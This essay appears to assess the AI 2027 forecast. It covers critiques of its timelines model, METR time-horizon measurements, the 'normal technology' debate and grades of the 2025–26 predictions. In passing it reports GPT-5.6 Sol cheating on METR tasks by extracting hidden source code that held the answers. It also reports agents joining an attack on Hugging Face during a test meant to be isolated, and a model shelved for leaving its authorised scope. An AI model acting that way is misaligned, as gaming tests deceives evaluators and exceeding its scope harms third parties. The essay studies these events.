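### Running the model backwards

titotal also found that the model didn't give sensible answers for past years, because of how its code let AI speed up its own development. With Lifland's figures, the progress multiplier rises from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and the code increased it by the same factor for each equal step of progress. Halfway through that progress, the multiplier was 3.06, or √(1.1 × 8.5).

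The same rule gives a multiplier below 1 when extended back in time, which would mean that AI tools once made researchers slower. With Jurkovic's figures, the rule implies that overall progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic work by only 3% to 30%.

Lifland had meant to apply the rule to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, the gain would be 0.87 and the multiplier 1.87. This mistake was the bug that had brought the model's median forward by nine months. With it fixed, the superexponential curve passes much closer to METR's early measurements, while the exponential curve misses the earliest few by more than before. AI Futures Project attributed the better fit largely to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication, and said that doing so would have exposed the bug.

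Peter Johnson's feedback had already led Lifland to revise the model in May. By Lifland's figures, the two sets of corrections together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Lifland first replied that the critique would not significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

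### The write-up and the graph

The team's preferred model, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AIs saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess where the S-shaped curve in the supplement levels off, and they chose 2.0. If they had chosen 1.4, AIs would never have reached the saturation score of 1.5. When titotal used software to estimate the ceiling instead, the resulting curve showed AIs already close to it.

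Instead of the curve, the code used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. These differed from the curve and from each other. titotal at first accused the team of leaving the dates out of the supplement, but apologised after finding them in a table. AI Futures Project reworded the passage and dropped RE-Bench from its next model, admitting that the step was largely a result of working in a hurry. Zvi thought the dispute over the ceiling was a nitpick, because any ceiling comfortably above human performance gives similar dates.

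The complaint about a graph is more serious, because far more people saw the graph than the code. It showed METR's measurements with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The first version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which the curve fitted badly. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. The team later found that the code for the graph was also wrong, because it made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon easier instead of each doubling of the horizon.

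Alexander had called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and when OpenAI's next models came close to it, Kokotajlo wrote that the data seemed consistent with superexponential growth, though it was "way too early to call". The team apologised for the mistake but argued that it had hurt their own case, because the curve ran above the model's typical path in 2025 and AIs that only kept up with the curve were therefore ahead of the model. This is correct, but a few points on a steep line are evidence that horizons are growing quickly. The team grants that they are little evidence of whether the growth is speeding up, which was the controversial part.

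### Six curves through the same points

Two curves with three adjustable parameters each can fit METR's data from 2019 to early 2025 almost equally well. One is the team's superexponential curve with a shrinkage of 8.4%, which reaches infinity by 2030. The other, titotal's own, speeds up more gently and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal then presents six curves, each with a plausible story, and endorses none. The dates below show when each curve reaches the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

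| Curve and its story | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential case, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
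| Progress levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog, but they drew a different lesson from it. They argued that with so few measurements, the fit to past data should count for little either way, and forecasters have to rely on conceptual arguments. This position is consistent, but it makes their main reason for expecting superexponential growth hard to overturn with any measurement made before the curve bends upward.

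### Whether a rough model beats none

titotal argued that people should not base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical basis or has matched existing data, and that this one had neither, yet people were changing their lives because of it. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid forecasting. He gave the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so whether to go depends partly on when AGI arrives. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding has in effect forecast that it is far away. Lifland would rather base such a choice on a flawed model and his own judgement than on judgement alone.

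Zvi also thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He agreed with another commenter that being the least bad model available isn't enough, but he thought this one was good enough to use. He thought the criticisms changed the dates but not the basic story. He also argued that more uncertainty makes earlier dates more plausible as well as later ones. One of his readers replied that this hardly applies here, because a forecast of 2027 can be too late by a year or two but too early by decades. The two large corrections to the model support the reader, since both made its median later.

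The critique recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team agreed and added that such plans must also hold up if AGI comes soon, which can be difficult. Someone in AI policy who expects AGI in three years might join the government at once, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could do poorly in either case.

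The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's post was the peer review. The post was a good review, but it arrived eleven weeks after AI 2027 was published, when most people who would ever read the scenario had probably done so. Lifland said that almost none of the outside readers before publication had looked at the timelines model, and that none had raised titotal's objections. He estimated that the model got about 5% as much effort as the story. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, said that he had read only a little of AI 2027 in draft, though the team says it sent him the whole site.

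Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that much of the argument missed the point. He said the forecasters had a detailed picture in their heads and used the graphs to check that it didn't contradict known trends. Kokotajlo said this was partly right but understated the role of the models, which had helped to move his own median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the models had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

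This check was weak because almost half of its runs used a curve that ends at about the same date wherever it starts. The corrected model still gave 2027 a substantial chance, but its median had moved to more than two years after the story's date. Many readers had also assumed that the model generated the story. Lifland said he had hesitated to add a prominent warning about how much the forecast relied on judgement because he worried that people would dismiss it, and admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The team has since added such a warning.

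### What METR has measured since

METR's later results are a partial test of these curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour on the enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The table compares the horizons of three later models with projections from that starting point at different growth rates, without any extra speed-up from AI.

| Model and release | METR's 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter |
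|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.8 hours |

Progress beat all three curves. But the model projected 80% horizons, and GPT-5's was 26 minutes at release, 1.7 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15, which matches the old seven-month doubling time. AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about four months by counting from the model's publication on 1 April 2025 instead of Claude's release in February. However, they counted 3.2 months from 1 April to GPT-5's release on 7 August. The gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of a little over five months. The same two AIs can therefore support a doubling time of three months or seven, depending on the tasks and the success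 rate.

Over longer periods the acceleration is clearer. METR's January figures put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Shorter periods contain fewer models, so the last figure is the least certain. Growth may be superexponential, or it may have changed once, around 2024, from one steady rate to a faster one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, favours the second explanation. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can't keep growing so much faster than the rest.

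In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at four months per doubling, so it hardly affects the trend. METR said it was concerned because it was running out of tasks hard enough for the models, which made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

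METR's test suite never had many hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours. Only 14 tasks fell in that range, and their topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar results from other datasets. The January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped for only a few months, because an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

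Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

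*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that needs judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

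These results are enough to reject the first two curves in titotal's table. An 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% one, so Claude Opus 4.6 would have had an 80% horizon of two to three hours in February 2026. For that horizon to reach a month and a half of work by the middle of the year, it would have had to double nearly seven times in under five months, and METR's data show nothing close. The seven-month trend looks too slow for 2024 to 2026, at least for 50% horizons on software tasks. A steady doubling every three to four months, a gentle acceleration, and a fast stretch that ends in a slowdown all remain possible.

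*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's own measure doesn't yet support a superexponential curve that bends later very well, but that a horizon based on matching human reliability supports it more strongly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses evidence from real work to argue the opposite, that the 80% horizon on tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implies.

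More measurements of the same kind won't soon show whether the curve bends upward. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve needs about two years to reach four times the height of one with a constant doubling time, and METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction. Lifland expects the bend to become substantial when AIs can do tasks that take people weeks to months, but METR's older suite stops being reliable at 16 hours, or two working days.

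## Objections from slow adoption and real-world limits

METR's curves track what AI can do on tests, but a model can pass every test and still change little outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use this distinction to argue against forecasts like AI 2027 in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after the scenario appeared. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

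### Why good models are not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is its wider spread, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Each step has its own speed limit, so a jump in invention doesn't cause a jump in diffusion.

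Adoption is most limited where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models are harder to check. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it could flag cases that doctors had already recognized.

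Learning by practice is also slower outside a computer. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took more than two decades because companies couldn't put unsafe cars on public roads to gather experience. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, one company at a time. Privacy rules limit how far companies can pool these lessons. Gaining new knowledge may require drug trials or economic experiments, and societies will limit how fast those can run.

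Skeptics cite electricity as their main precedent for slow adoption. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics still showed little gain from it. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

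Like Kannegieter and Schwarz, Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of judging AI by skills that are easy to grade. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which mostly tests recall of legal knowledge. Preparing a legal filing is hard to turn into a benchmark because it has no single right answer, but automating it would change the profession far more than automating recall would. They add that once machines do a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks, so economically valuable work keeps shifting towards whatever AI can't yet do.

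All this explains well why a better model doesn't raise economic growth the following year. The forecast that adoption will take decades has weaker support, because it comes from comparisons with machines that firms had to buy and install. Firms can use a chatbot without doing either, although reorganising their work around it may take just as long.

### Power, and who holds it

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass people. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have gained it through tools rather than better brains. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect those people to keep up except in a few activities that reward fast calculation, such as chess. To test this view, they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting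 elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier experiment in which people gave away a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the donation result, and it is fair, but few experiments that would satisfy them could be run ethically.

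If people using AI can keep up with AI acting alone, controlling AI is an engineering problem. Companies can audit systems before using them, monitor them for odd behaviour, limit their access to what a task requires, and add automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. In self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious company and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large omission because the scenario they argue against is about two governments in an arms race.

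### The reply from the AI 2027 side

Scott Alexander led the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in the summer of 2025. It first disputes the evidence on adoption. Alexander argues that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors did not wait for a better sepsis tool before using AI. A 2024 study found that 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in one year.

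Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that giving people access to a tool is different from getting them to use it for something important. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are for nearly the same activity at about the same time, so at least one of the surveys must be inaccurate about how doctors work.

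Alexander's more important point is that AI 2027 needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI, which makes this dispute almost irrelevant to the scenario. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models on their own research. If that research speeds up enough, hospitals' reluctance to buy software can't slow it. Alexander adds that once the companies have superintelligence, they can use it to get around the remaining obstacles.

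Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard this as the decisive question. They think AI could improve its own design without becoming superintelligent, because many of the limits on what it can do come from the outside world, and a better design wouldn't remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. The AI 2027 team still has to show that skills gained inside a company carry over to politics, medicine and war, while Narayanan and Kapoor have to show why AIs that do research better than any person couldn't learn those skills quickly.

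Their reason is that learning from real-world practice is slow. Alexander answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so learning to drive need not take two decades. He says current AI needs too much data, but he sees no reason why future AI should. A reader objected under his post that a teenager starts with balance, vision and reflexes that took a very long time to evolve. This weakens the example but doesn't show that AI must learn slowly, since an AI could also start with skills from other training. How much existing skills help in learning a new one is an open question, and neither side has measured it.

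On superintelligence, Alexander accepts that people can argue endlessly about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but points out that both were plainly cleverer than a tree shrew. He also sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level, since record-holders have usually been surpassed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because by human performance they mean what people can do with their tools, which rises as the tools improve. The disagreement is then about whether people add anything once their tools are good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

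Alexander agrees that auditing and monitoring will help while AI is near human level, and the slowdown ending of AI 2027 uses such methods. He doubts they would work against a much more capable AI, so he considers alignment indispensable. He argues that a good password stops ordinary thieves, but an agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because more research might show that the true risk is zero. Alexander replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which their essay treats as an ordinary risk, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the coronavirus on similar grounds.

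A later critique from a national-security viewpoint, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This matters for the forecast dates because a single company could automate its research in 2027 even if AI spread through the economy no faster than personal computers did.

### What both sides signed

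In July 2025, several participants in this debate spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future but found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, drafted a joint text from their conversations, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it with him until all of them could sign it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

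They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they define as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Before then, they expect that automating one part of research will shift the bottleneck to another, and that firms will hand over work slowly. They also agreed that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the world would not be normal at all. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team accepted this "only barely".

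Both camps thought AI could match the best experts on nearly all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was below 1% when it released the test in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard version in September. Both camps also thought that in 2029 an AI asked to book a flight to Paris might still occasionally fail in a way no travel agent would.

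Both camps expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematics, unlike much of science, needs no laboratory. Even so, the manuscripts are closer to independent discovery than either camp expected AIs to get by 2029.

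The signatories wanted AI companies to be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They opposed giving today's AIs control of critical systems and agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long contact with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. They also read tests such as RE-Bench as evidence of how close that is, while Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores reveal little about whether AI can do the job.

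Under the agreement, both theories predict high test scores, slow diffusion and occasional absurd failures until strong AGI arrives, so readers cannot use any of those observations to tell which theory is right. The signatories recognised this and said they were working together on better indicators.

### Long timelines without normality

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, reaches a late date by a different argument. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spring, he argued that fast progress on benchmarks hides how many of the abilities a worker needs are still missing. These include staying coherent over months, acting without supervision, and making sense of images and physical situations. He and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected AI that could replace a remote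 worker in 2045 or later.

Erdil also thinks that large new abilities tend to follow large increases in computing power, and that the economy must be able to pay for the next increases. A thousand times the computing power of a $10 billion data centre would cost $10 trillion at constant prices, about a third of annual US output. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but AI would still have to earn a lot of money first. Aschenbrenner started from the same limit on spending and concluded that AGI would probably come before companies reached it, whereas Erdil thinks AI will still lack important abilities when they do.

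On this view, adoption funds progress, so the AI Futures Project can't set adoption aside as Alexander does. Erdil also doubts that automated researchers could make progress without it, because they would lack the chips for their experiments. But he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's long-run effects. He and Besiroglu expect that the economy could double every year or two once AI can do most work.

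The weak point in Erdil's forecast is that its 2045 date depends on revenue growth slowing far below the recent rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue went from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. If it kept more than tripling every year, it would pass $10 trillion in about five years, though hardly anyone expects that.

### What firms reported in 2026

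In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage of AI development and adoption. He uses benchmarks for methods, studies of people at work for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage, when firms adapt.

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months between late 2025 and mid-2026, with the question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a point a month, or in about three and a half if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Either would be faster than the adoption of electricity, but the survey counts a firm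 as a user whether AI runs its accounts or tidies its emails. The figure is weak evidence about automated research, because the companies that matter there are too few to affect a national percentage.

McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electrified factories well, but it would also fit the early stage of a faster transition, since firms pay for new tools before they reorganise around them. The answers are managers' own estimates, and profits may understate the gains if competition passes them to customers.

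Software is the most informative case because it is closest to what AI researchers do. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If the 180% means that coding went 2.8 times as fast, the 30% rise in releases would be consistent with coding having been about 36% of the work and nothing else having sped up. The slowest steps limit the overall gain, so lines of code are a poor measure of what people get from software.

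AI 2027 had already assumed a large loss of this kind. Its superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer but speeds up research only fivefold. The software result is therefore evidence against inferring a research boom from the amount of code AI writes, but it contradicts little in the scenario. AI researchers also don't need customers, so the missing downloads aren't relevant to their work. Only direct measurements inside AI companies could show how much AI speeds up their research.

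### A sceptic's list for the end of 2027

Some sceptics have made dated predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt (2025) made more than twenty predictions about the end of 2027 so that he could be proved wrong.

Lunt's main reason is that language models are good at "shallow" thinking, meaning recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that makes new connections. He blames their design, in which a model works through a fixed number of layers for each word and then, he says, has its working memory wiped. He overstates this, because a model choosing the next word can use what its layers computed for earlier words. But he is right that it can't revise those results and has to build on them.

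With a year to go, several of Lunt's claims look sound. No government committee has the power to halt an AI project, and nobody has publicly shown that Chinese spies stole a leading model's weights. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Lunt also predicted that AI would stay on task much longer and learn to beat unfamiliar video games, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores point that way.

Several of Lunt's other predictions look doubtful. He expected broad agreement that language models had hit a plateau, but the leading test scores rose steeply in 2026. He expected no important scientific results except by accident, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results in mathematics. He also wrote that nothing "particularly scary" would happen. METR's investigation found that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during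 a test that should have been isolated. OpenAI later shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. In AI 2027, a safety team asks to go back to an older model, which Lunt had dismissed as "sci-fi Hollywood stuff".

Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, though he thought AI might already be able to tell a funny new joke. When Kokotajlo pressed him for a date, Lunt guessed 2050 for the superhuman coder and called the guess almost worthless. He therefore disagrees with Lifland and Kokotajlo far more about the 2030s than about 2027, and most of his list can't test that disagreement. His prediction that models will be reasoning in readable text at the end of 2027 is a better test, because the scenario has OpenBrain abandon readable reasoning in March 2027.

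## How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 compare with events

Lunt's list has a year to run, but all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and most of those for 2026 have come due. The AI Futures Project published the first systematic comparison of its own scenario with events, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. It concluded that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

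### The authors' grades for 2025

The team gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the best score was 72% when AI 2027 appeared. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, a rise of 13 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points, so the pace was 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

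That is a harsh way to grade a forecast that covers only a few months, because a delay of a few months looks like near-total failure. Still, the best score at the end of the year was 81%, lower than AI 2027 had predicted for the middle of the year.

The predictions about money were more accurate. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than predicted. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the rise took six months instead of two or three.

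METR's 80% time horizon gets two grades, 1.04 and 0.66, from the same measurements. The 1.04 comes from comparing METR's results with a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 comes from using the steeper curve on the team's published graph, a curve the model had not produced. The team says its newer model would have given a pace between the two. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team told the public. The 1.04 is better evidence about the model, though it is too early to show whether the trend bends upwards.

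Computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before the story was published, and the team's best guess is that no company had since trained a model with substantially more computation. The companies keep these figures secret, and the team says its estimate is extremely uncertain.

The prediction for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, did worst, partly because the team lowered its estimate of the starting point. Suppose a forecaster estimates a speed-up of 1.1 in early 2025 and predicts 1.5 a year later. If the speed-up was really 1.0 at the start and 1.1 a year later, AI has made some progress, but none measured from the forecaster's original estimate. Roughly the same thing happened here, since the team now estimates that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated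 for the start of the year. When Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, discussed the 17% grade for uplift, the AI 2027 team replied that the grade describes the rate of change and is low mostly because of the revised starting point. The revision still counts against the scenario, because if AI was helping researchers less than the team believed in 2025, the feedback loop that drives the scenario started from a lower level.

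The team averaged the results within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across the categories. This gives between 58% and 66%, depending on the details. Averaging the individual predictions gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen are about computing power, where the authors did well. They prefer the first method because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will make possible. That is a sound reason, and leading with the less flattering figure also counts in their favour as graders.

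The predictions without numbers are harder to score. AI 2027 described an agent advertised as able to order a burrito. OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a similar example, an animation of it booking a trip, and few people adopted it. Coding agents took off, as predicted. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The authors concede that some of the predictions were easy. The passage on how companies train models to follow a written Spec was already true when AI 2027 was published.

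AI 2027 made two clear mistakes in this part. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its authors now think the real lead was between zero and two months. A reader complained that they had not said which company was ahead, and doubted that any was, since each had specialised in different things. AI 2027 also predicted that 2025 would bring no more unprovoked incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted only some of this, so the authors call it a potential counterexample.

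All these grades come from people whose reputations are at stake, and who chose the categories and estimated some of the outcomes, including uplift. The team published its spreadsheet, but there are few outside checks. One comparison is with a survey in which other forecasters answered separate questions about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results, though the AI Futures Project helped to write it. The respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of the year. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, a far bigger error than AI 2027's.

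### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 was published 21 months before January 2027, when its year of takeoff begins. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and takeoff runs from December 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects companies to add computing power and staff more slowly as time goes on, and with that adjustment the period moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found a pace of 70% to 90%. This grade isn't comparable with the earlier one because the team had dropped its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which probably raised the average, and its predictions about computing power in late 2025, which probably lowered it. It also began to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. The team calculated that a pace of 75% would lead to automated coding by mid-2027, using January 2027 as the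 scenario's date for that milestone. The scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, arrives in March 2027, and the same calculation with that date gives about November 2027.

The biggest new miss in the August grading was on how much the public cares about AI. The team's chosen survey showed no change, although the team thought AI was plainly a bigger topic than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. "China Wakes Up", the story's title for mid-2026, had not happened. The team also doubted that the leading companies had reached RAND's third security level, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

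A single figure for pace also hides the most informative result, which is that revenue was ahead of the scenario and uplift was far behind it. AI 2027 would end in much the same way if OpenBrain earned half as much, provided it could raise the money for its chips, but the ending depends on uplift. Stretching the timeline to fit a 65% pace assumes that the same ending will arrive later. If the lagging part is what makes progress accelerate, events might not reach that ending by this route.

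### The predictions for 2026

The table compares AI 2027's main predictions for 2026 with what had happened by early December.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up algorithmic progress 1.5 times early in the year and 1.9 times by its end | Most estimates from mid-2026 imply less than 1.5 | Behind |
| 80% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, early in the year | Anthropic reported about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February | Behind |
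| 85% on Cybench, a test of hacking | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, in July | Probably met |
| The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue | Anthropic had $81 billion at the end of October | Ahead |
| The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its flotation in November | Behind |
| AIs have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | Longer than METR's older tests can measure | Probably behind |
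| The stock market rises 30% | The S&P 500 was up about 8% on 3 December | Wrong so far |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The survey measure of public concern was flat in August | Behind on the survey |
| The Defense Department contracts with the leading company late in the year | OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 | Right, but over a year late in the story |
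| A company first withholds a model from the public in January 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026 | Sooner than predicted |

AI 2027 uses the two test scores as shorthand for human ability. It equates 85% on Cybench with a top professional team working on problems that take it four hours, and 80% on OSWorld with a skilled person who is not an expert. But its note on 2025 puts such a person at 70% on OSWorld, so by that standard the models reached human level early in 2026, even though they missed the predicted score. This is weak evidence that people can rely on the models, since agents in the scenario pass tests but bungle errands.

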